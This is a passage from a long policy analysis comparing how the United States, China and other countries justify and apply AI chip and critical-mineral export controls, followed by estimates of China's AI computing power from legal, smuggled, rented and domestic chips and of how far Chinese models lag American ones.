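The remote-access rule does reasonably well on the first test. Its threshold targets large-scale training, and BIS has exempted the software that recommends videos and products. The exemption for American-owned data centres in the five listed countries is harder to judge. Microsoft is probably less likely than an unknown start-up to let chips reach China. But the exemption depends only on nationality, not on a company's record of compliance, and it gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones that has little to do with Chinese weapons.

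The American record on the second test is poor. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. It allowed them again in July, and Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. In December Trump approved sales of the stronger H200 and said the government would take 25% of the proceeds, a payment that does nothing to keep the chips from the Chinese army.

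The timing of the administration's tighter rules raises the same doubt. Reuters noted that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings with Beijing (AsiaOne). A defender could reply that the remote-access rule closed a real gap, regardless of its timing, and that the administration has never authorised sales of Blackwell chips to China. That is true, and it suggests that Washington treats the strongest chips as a security matter and everything below them as negotiable.

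American practice is fairly consistent with American promises, mainly because the promises are so modest. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to The CyberWire, but the White House official Michael Kratsios said around the same time, "We totally reject global governance of AI." A government with this view can sign a voluntary text on scientific collaboration without feeling bound to change any rule. The bigger inconsistency is between what American officials say about danger and what they are prepared to trade.

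### China's case against overstretching

China has described its position in similar terms for years. When it published a white paper on global governance in June 2026, Zhou Haibing, deputy head of its economic planning agency, said China "firmly rejected closed and exclusive development models" and technological monopolies. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) also reports his claim that China has promoted the global sharing of technology through open-source development. In response to the November rule, the foreign ministry accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries" (Xinhua).

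The best version of the Chinese case starts from Sullivan's speech. If the United States needs the largest possible lead, then any Chinese progress in AI is a threat, and China could not remove that threat by behaving better. Under arms control, a state that gives up a weapon or admits inspectors can normally expect some relief in return. The chip controls give Chinese companies no way to earn such relief. A company headquartered in China faces the limit on renting abroad even if it has never dealt with the army.

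China can also point to losses in other countries. The American rules bind companies that sell chips or rent out data centre capacity in countries that never agreed to them. A Malaysian operator that turns away a Chinese customer to comply, for example, loses business because of a law that Malaysia's parliament did not pass.

China's practice clearly supports its words in one respect. Its companies release many of their best models as open weights, while the leading American laboratories keep their strongest models private. Researchers anywhere can download and study Moonshot's Kimi or DeepSeek's models, which may be more useful to a scientist without much money than a summit declaration. This openness is real so far, but it is also good business for companies that are behind and need users, and Beijing could restrict it if a Chinese model ever took a clear lead.

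American officials would answer that a serious military rival can't expect the United States to supply it. They could add that China withholds goods, technology and companies from others on security grounds.

### Does China keep to its own standard?

Beijing describes some of its own restrictions as countermeasures that it would not have needed if Washington had not acted first. It describes others as ordinary rules to stop the spread of weapons, like those many countries have. Both defences are legitimate in principle, so each measure has to be judged separately.

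#### Gallium, germanium and antimony

In December 2024, the day after Washington extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, China's commerce ministry issued Announcement No. 46 on exports to the United States of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The first clause bans such exports to American military users or for military purposes. The second covers gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in chips, infrared optics and cutting tools. Under this clause, exports to any American buyer were "not to be permitted in principle", according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Graphite exports had to pass stricter checks on the buyer and the use.

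The announcement works well as a countermeasure, since it followed the American one within a day and applies only to the United States. Its second clause is far too broad for a non-proliferation rule, because it shut out makers of light bulbs as well as makers of missiles. The phrase "not permitted in principle" is close to the presumption of refusal that BIS applied to advanced chips for China until January 2026.

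China has since separated the two clauses. It suspended the second in November 2025 as relations improved, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The military clause stayed in force throughout, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms. China thus kept the clause that fits a military danger and used the other for bargaining, much as the United States has done with Blackwell chips and the H200.

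#### Rare earths

Rare earths are a group of metals used in powerful magnets, lasers and many kinds of electronics. China had 91% of the world's capacity to refine them in 2024, according to S&P Global figures in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). This gives China control over one link in the supply chain comparable to TSMC's or ASML's control over others.

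In April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven of the heavier rare earths. The controls, which are still in force, apply to every destination, so carmakers in Europe, Japan and India ran short of magnets although their governments had not provoked China. This makes the controls poorly targeted as a countermeasure. They are easier to defend as a non-proliferation rule, because some of the metals are important in missiles and fighter aircraft and the licence requirement treats all countries alike, at least formally.

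China's measures of October 2025 are the hardest to reconcile with its complaints. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China responded with a rule that would have required foreign manufacturers to get a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the product's value. China would also have reviewed exports case by case if the buyer wanted the materials for advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

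This is almost exactly what China calls long-arm jurisdiction when the United States does it. The American rule is stricter in one way, since it sets no minimum share for advanced chips in foreign servers. China never fully applied its version. In November 2025 it suspended the October measures for a year, and it has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) lists industrial diamonds, lithium battery technology and certain rare earths as covered by the extension. Despite the suspension, the October rule shows that Beijing accepts the principle of controlling what foreigners do with its materials, including for AI research.

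#### Algorithms and the sale of Manus

China also keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. In August 2020, while Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added to it algorithms that recommend content to individual users. In December 2023, it banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets.

The 2020 addition looks like a reply to American pressure, and it gave Beijing a say in any sale. It is much harder to defend as a security measure, because BIS saw no need to restrict recommender systems in its remote-access rule. If BIS is right, China has been controlling a commercial secret. States often do this, but it is very different from sharing technology with the world.

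Manus, which makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as research and bookings), is an even clearer case. Its founders are Chinese, but they had moved its headquarters to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began to examine whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, which runs China's investment screening, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

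China's prohibition was not a response to any American measure against Manus, and the product was neither a weapon nor part of one. China also applied its law to a company based in another country because of where the technology and the founders came from. American officials use the same reasoning when they trace a Singapore subsidiary to its parent in Beijing. China can fairly say that CFIUS would have blocked a Chinese purchase of a similar American company. The two governments would then be acting alike, but that doesn't make the prohibition compatible with China's opposition to security-based barriers in AI.

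#### Defence companies, drones and printers

China has also penalised American defence companies, often after arms sales to Taiwan, and sanctioned 20 of them in December 2025. These measures do little damage to open research because they target particular arms makers for a stated reason, and those companies sell very little in China. Of all China's restrictions, these come closest to fitting the exception for military trade in Article XXI of the GATT.

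In August 2026 China's commerce ministry responded to a series of American restrictions on Chinese telecoms, drones, routers and other products. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that the ministry ordered case-by-case review of drone exports to the United States and banned six American organisations from dealings with China because they had supported sanctions relating to Xinjiang. China also began a national security review of imported printers and copiers. A ministry spokesperson called the package "overall restrained" and a necessary response.

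The drone controls are defensible both as a countermeasure and as a security rule, since Washington had restricted Chinese drones first and drones are plainly useful in war. The printer review is harder to defend. An office copier can leak documents, but the United States could say the same of the Chinese routers it restricts. In the same statement, China accused Washington of overstretching national security.

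China's dispute with Japan is a useful test of its position because Beijing cannot blame American controls there. In February 2026 the commerce ministry added Japanese organisations to its export control list, which it described as a way to curb Japan's "remilitarization". It put 20 more, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on a watch list, saying it could not verify who would use its dual-use exports to them. Japan had not cut China off from rare earths. Controls on exports to a rival's arms industry are common, but a watch list that includes a carmaker raises the same question of scope as BIS's listings of Chinese companies.

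| Chinese measure | A reply to an American measure? | A good fit with a military danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users, December 2024 | Yes, a day later | Yes |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for any US buyer (suspended) | Yes, a day later | No, it covers civilian buyers |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | Partly, but it covers all countries | Partly |
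| Control of foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths, October 2025 (suspended) | Partly, but it covers all countries | Partly |
| Licences for recommendation algorithms, 2020 | Probably | No |
| Prohibition of the Manus sale, April 2026 | No | No |
| Sanctions on 20 US defence companies, December 2025 | Yes, to arms sales | Yes |
| Review of drone exports to the US, August 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Listing of Japanese organisations, February 2026 | No | Partly |

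China's defence therefore holds for only some of its measures. It fails most clearly for the controls on algorithms and AI companies, the measures closest to the subject of its pledges. However, US controls on AI have a much larger effect than China's, because Meta can hire other engineers to build an agent, while a Chinese laboratory cannot easily replace a hundred thousand Nvidia chips.

### Controls under the trade truce

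Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce at their meeting in South Korea in October 2025. Each side suspended some of its newest restrictions for about a year. China suspended its October rare-earth rules, and the United States suspended its rule on companies half owned by listed ones. Later meetings extended the truce to 10 January 2027 and produced a plan to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods and a joint Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November (Ng). The tariff cuts apply to that amount on each side, and China Money Network found no starting date for them in the first accounts of the Shenzhen summit.

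China prepared for that summit by extending its suspensions. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) dates the rare-earth extension to 9 November, a week before BIS released the remote-access rule. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against that rule, but its next notable move, on 24 November, was to extend the gallium suspension too. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that analysts thought the timing roughly matched that of the truce. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a commerce ministry institute, told Global Times that the extension was a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

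Beijing may have held back because it correctly understood the dispute within the American administration. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told reporters that Chinese officials see that split as a cause of the new rule, and that they have good reason to protect their relationship with Trump (China Money Network). Retaliation in November would have strengthened the people in Washington who wanted more controls. Short extensions also preserve the threat of retaliation, since the gallium ban returns at the end of January if China does nothing.

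The calm may not last. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for stricter chip controls when they take their seats in January. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The truce helps trade but weakens the security reasons both governments gave for their controls. If China needs to control rare earths to prevent proliferation, an American promise on tariffs does not make those exports any safer. Likewise, if the United States needs its rule on the subsidiaries of dangerous companies, a Chinese concession does not make those subsidiaries less dangerous. Each government could correctly reply that it kept its most important controls. The restrictions they bargained with had the weakest security justification.

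### Europe and the chipmaking countries of Asia

American allies have endorsed more openness pledges than the United States, and most of them also control chips or chipmaking machines. The European Union's formula is that publicly funded research should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". This allows for conflict between openness and control, and like Article XXI it leaves each government to decide what is necessary. In 2025 the European Commission added advanced computing chips, some chipmaking equipment and quantum computers to the EU's common list of dual-use goods, which need a licence from a national government to leave the Union.

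The Netherlands matters mainly because of ASML. It has never allowed the company to ship its most advanced machines to China, and since September 2023 it has also required licences for some of the older generation. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that year that the controls should keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, prevent unwanted dependence on others and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Only the first is a security aim in the usual sense, and the aim of preserving leadership is open to the same objection as Sullivan's lead.

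Dutch ministers present their controls as neutral between countries because exporters need a licence for any destination outside the EU, but the controls mostly affect sales to China. In September 2025 the government also took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen, fearing that its owner would move production and know-how to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run out of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks. On the second test, the Netherlands did no better than the United States or China.

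Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Its government says the rule is not aimed at any particular country, but exporters can use a simpler procedure for about 40 friendly destinations, which do not include China. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all endorsed the Paris statement on AI. All three can argue that the statement concerns AI while their controls concern machines, relying on the distinction between knowledge and goods. This argument is stronger for them than for the United States, because a lithography machine is further from a researcher's daily work than a rented chip.

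Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China and need American permission to keep supplying them with equipment, so the South Korean government has spent much of its effort asking Washington for exemptions. Its main complaint about American controls is that they hurt Korean companies. South Korea also guards its own knowledge by requiring companies to get approval before exporting many "national core technologies", including some for memory chips.

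Taiwan cannot sign UN resolutions because it has no seat, but it controls the most important chip factories. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of organisations that can receive strategic goods only under licence. Few governments have a more obvious security reason, because China claims the island and does not rule out taking it by force. Taiwan has also shown that chip controls can easily serve other purposes. In September 2025 it cited national security when it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which was downgrading Taiwan's representative office. It suspended the restrictions two days later.

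### India, Brazil and the Gulf states

Countries that make few advanced chips tend to want compute from America, investment and cheap models from China, and as few conditions as possible from either. India pursued all of this at the New Delhi summit, where the declaration favoured wider access to AI and was positive about open-source applications. The Indian government buys time on thousands of chips and offers it to Indian researchers and start-ups at a subsidised price. The November rule is fairly lenient towards India because India is not on the list of five countries, although a data centre in Mumbai would need a licence to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

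India also restricts China in the name of security. In April 2020 it began requiring government approval for investments from countries with which it shares a land border. That June, after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers on the Himalayan frontier, it began a series of bans that now covers TikTok and hundreds of other Chinese apps. That clash gives India a better claim to an "emergency in international relations" for the app bans than the United States has for its chip controls, although few of the apps had any obvious military use.

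Brazil is on the American list, even though it is far from China and its data centre industry is much smaller than Malaysia's. In December 2025, TikTok announced a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará, with planned investment of more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion). If its chips are used only to recommend videos, BIS's exception should exempt it from the limit on Chinese customers. A Brazilian-owned operator would still need a licence to import the chips. Brazil could use its rare earths to bargain, since its known reserves are the second largest after China's and both powers want other countries' minerals.

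The Gulf states have accepted American conditions more readily than most. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, and the November rule formally restored that requirement (Morrison Foerster). To win American trust, G42, the leading Emirati AI company, removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised large shipments of Blackwell chips to G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

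The Emirates also belong to BRICS, whose leaders called in Rio for technological autonomy. G42 obtained more compute than almost any university or company in the developing world, but only after accepting limits on its work with China. Its choice suggests that a country without chip factories must give up some autonomy to get that much compute.

### South-East Asia's answer to the November rule

Four of the five countries on BIS's list are in South-East Asia, where the data centre industry is booming, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026).

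Singapore was the first to respond. On the day BIS released the rule, a government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law" and said it does not condone companies that use their association with it to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). The next morning, two ministries added that they were studying the details (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026).

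The statement is careful. Singapore's ministers have said before that the country enforces export controls agreed by many countries but has no legal duty to enforce those imposed by one country alone. The country does act when someone lies to a supplier. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the final destination of servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. This approach lets Singapore protect its reputation without endorsing the American rules, while leaving Chinese companies free under its own law to do business there.

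Malaysia has more at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that operators should comply with the new restrictions. He also asked Washington for clarification and said Malaysia was investigating alleged re-exports of chips. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government would notify all 117 approved data centre projects once it had the official requirements.

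Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating two weeks later. He accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia had concerns about the rule but also had to consider the American companies that invest in its semiconductor industry.

Anwar can keep Malaysia open to Chinese investors, because Malaysian law determines who may build there, but he cannot supply them with Nvidia chips. A Chinese company may therefore be allowed to build a data centre in Johor and still need an American licence to equip it with those chips. Meanwhile, the exemption for American firms, the part Anwar accepts, makes it easier for Microsoft to expand nearby. His objection is essentially the principle in paragraph 6 of resolution 78/311 that a business environment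 should not discriminate. He has a better claim to that principle than Washington or Beijing, since Malaysia is asking both to invest on the same terms.

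## How have the controls changed China's access to computing power?

The most complete public estimate, from spring 2026, is that Chinese developers have access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a seventh of the world's AI compute. They rent more than a third of that abroad, in data centres like those Anwar wants to keep open to them. The controls have clearly reduced China's supply, but since mid-2025 the Chinese government has also kept out large numbers of chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell.

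### China's share of the world's AI compute

The most quoted figures come from the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a 40-member UN body. The report puts 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world.

The panel took these numbers from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose data stop in March 2025 and cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers. The dataset includes about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues think the country shares are fairly reliable, because they could check them against other data, but they warn that a machine's location does not determine who uses it. For example, a cluster in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if ByteDance rents all of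 it.

The size of the American lead also depends on how computing power is measured. The 75% and 15% shares are based on operations on 16-bit numbers, which gives the United States five times as much compute as China. Pilz and colleagues also convert each machine's performance into H100 equivalents, using the shortest number format its chips support. By that measure the United States has the equivalent of 850,000 H100s and China 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Newer chips gain the most from shorter formats, and American companies presumably own more of them.

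Most later estimates use "H100-equivalents", which compare a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100, regardless of its memory or software.

Other counts give China a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's figure for ownership is just over 5%, partly because it leaves out smuggled chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, tries to count all the compute Chinese developers can use.

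| What the estimate counts | China's share |
|---|---|
| Compute located in China, among the largest known clusters (March 2025) | 15% |
| Compute that has ended up in China since 2022, from customs records | About 10% |
| Compute that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips (end of 2025) | Just over 5% |
| Compute that Chinese developers can use, with smuggled and rented chips (early 2026) | About 14% |

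The estimate in the last row is the most relevant to a dispute about research, but also the least certain. Aqib Zakaria made it for ChinaTalk by adding up four sources of supply.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
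| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Two checks suggest that the total is about right. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI companies need to train their models and serve their users. He also arrived at 2.8 million, without having seen Zakaria's number, though he warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A reader also pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to the 1.8 million total of Zakaria's first three rows, which cover the chips inside China.

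### The H20 and the H200

The first year of chip controls did little to reduce Chinese developers' access to computing power. They had bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, and over the following year they bought 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, which are versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips. ChinaTalk counts each H800 as a full H100 because the two chips had about the same arithmetic speed.

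The limits of October 2023 were much tighter. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under them, has about 15% of the H100's speed. Chinese companies bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, worth almost $18 billion and equal in total to 224,000 H100s.

That number understates how useful the H20 is for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. During inference, chips spend much of their time reading parameters from memory, and an H20 reads memory faster than an H100, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. Measured by memory speed, China's H20s equal nearly 1.8 million H100s. BIS had restricted how fast chips could do arithmetic, so Nvidia could still sell China a chip that was very good for inference, though poor for training.

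In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips in the quarter ending that month, and it wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration relented in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308, in return for licences. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications.

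By then Beijing had turned against the H20. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the chip. Nvidia denied building in such functions. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, called it the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, so one H200 can do the training work of more than six H20s.

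The US government's share also rose, to 25%, and the government switched to collecting it through an import tariff. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States and pays the tariff before sending them to China. The detour makes little commercial sense, but a tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

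In May 2026 American officials approved chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, JD.com and Lenovo, but the deals stalled because the buyers also needed permission from Beijing (Forkast). The licences reportedly allowed each customer to buy up to 75,000 chips (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). Together, the ten companies could have bought up to 750,000.

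Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each by November, but around 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (AsiaOne). Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be some 80,000 chips.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had none in its forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Her statement came a day after BIS released the remote-access rule, but a simpler explanation may be that Nvidia had little to gain by sending more chips to customers who could not import those already waiting in Hong Kong.

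If Beijing released those 600,000 chips, China would gain more compute than it has bought legally from foreign companies since 2020, on ChinaTalk's figures.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers offer chips that the US would not license for export to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

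Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all from two cases. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed most of it on to China. In the second, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspectors found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

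Epoch AI then lowers the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a guess based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method starts from the black market inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips, and arrives at an estimate of 700,000 chips.

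The two methods agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Epoch AI says the evidence fits a detection rate of 10% nearly as well as 80%, and those rates imply very different totals.

Customs records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Epoch AI). Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

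Tighter controls probably increased smuggling. The Financial Times found that dealers sold over $1 billion worth of restricted chips in China between April and July 2025, while the US was blocking H20 sales to China. Because of the risk, buyers can pay up to double the manufacturer's price on the black market. Nvidia also doesn't repair smuggled chips, which makes large clusters of them harder to keep running.

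### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's best chips instead of smuggling them. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud company, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. The contract provides computing power equal to about 34,000 H100s, which is 45 times the amount that a data centre may now rent to Chinese customers without a licence. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in South-East Asia for five to seven years.

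Megaspeed is one of several firms that built a business on renting to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). American companies also take part. The largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate, a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle.

Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese customers rent in total. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Zakaria's figure of about a million H100-equivalents therefore combines known projects with a guess at the unknown ones.

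King instead sets a lower and an upper limit on how much computing power Chinese companies rent. The lower limit is about 670,000 H100-equivalents, the total of the deals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper limit, King starts with the 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not rent out compute, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American laboratories use and some smaller items leaves about 9 million. Chinese companies would have to rent every available chip in the world to reach that number, and King thinks the actual figure is probably near the lower limit.

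Rented chips seem useful for large training runs even when the data centres are far from China, although ChinaTalk doubts this. During training, the chips constantly exchange data with each other but exchange little with computers in China. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia. Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than distance.

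### Chips designed in China

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese-designed chips. Alibaba's chip division comes next with about 70,000, followed by Cambricon with about 44,000 and seven smaller suppliers.

Many of these chips contain foreign components. When engineers took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei has relied partly on foreign components that it stockpiled or smuggled in. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026.

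The memory shortage has shaped Huawei's chip production this year. Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half will use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Another 430,000 will use the foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 will use other smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 23 million H100-equivalents Nvidia will ship.

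Without foreign memory, Huawei's output might reach only a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei also obtained ten times as much smuggled memory as Chinese factories could supply to it that year, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's newer processors, also wastes a lot of silicon. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, was close to 40% for Huawei's AI chips, double the level of a year earlier. Bigger chips fail more often because one defect can ruin a whole chip. In the simplest model, the yield is *e* raised to the power −*AD*, where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area.

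This helps explain why Huawei made its newest processors smaller. The 910C joins two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 joins two of about 400. If 40% of the larger pieces work, the formula implies 0.14 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate about 58% of the smaller ones should work. Huawei would get over 40% more usable silicon from each wafer, but each chip contains less silicon. The Ascend 950 can do about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

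Developers also find Huawei's Ascend chips hard to use. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei has had more success linking large numbers of chips together. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses Ascend chips throughout, but has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre (Epoch AI).

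### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from these numbers. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI estimated a larger gap in cybersecurity in October 2026, with open-weight models six to seven months behind.

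China also produces many good models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence cites a count of 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. By the panel's figures, the United States had five times China's compute but fewer than twice as many notable models.

Growth in training compute allows a rough comparison of the two gaps. Leading developers have increased the compute they train with about fivefold each year, so a developer with a fifth of their compute can do the training runs they did a year ago. If compute were all that mattered, Chinese models should trail by a year or more.

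The measured gap is smaller for several reasons. Chinese developers can learn from papers and see from American products which ideas work. They can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using large numbers of fake accounts to do this with its models. A country with less compute overall can also concentrate it on a few training runs.

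The true gap is probably wider than three months, because American laboratories have stronger unreleased models and developers can tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks. Cybersecurity tests may be harder to tune for, which would fit the larger gap there.

Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a company can serve. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. They charge less and have fewer paying customers, so a shortage of chips is only part of the reason. But a company whose model is three months behind on a benchmark may be much further behind as a business if it cannot run enough copies of the model.

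### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In a December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than its leading American rivals and attributed this to less training compute.

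Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories could devote huge amounts of compute to research on their next models. His own team, he said, used most of its compute to meet customers' demand. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

The shortage sometimes affects customers too. Moonshot came close to its server limit and stopped taking new subscriptions while it added capacity (Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*). A writer who visited several Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, concluded that a lack of compute was holding them back (Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*). The article cites one estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

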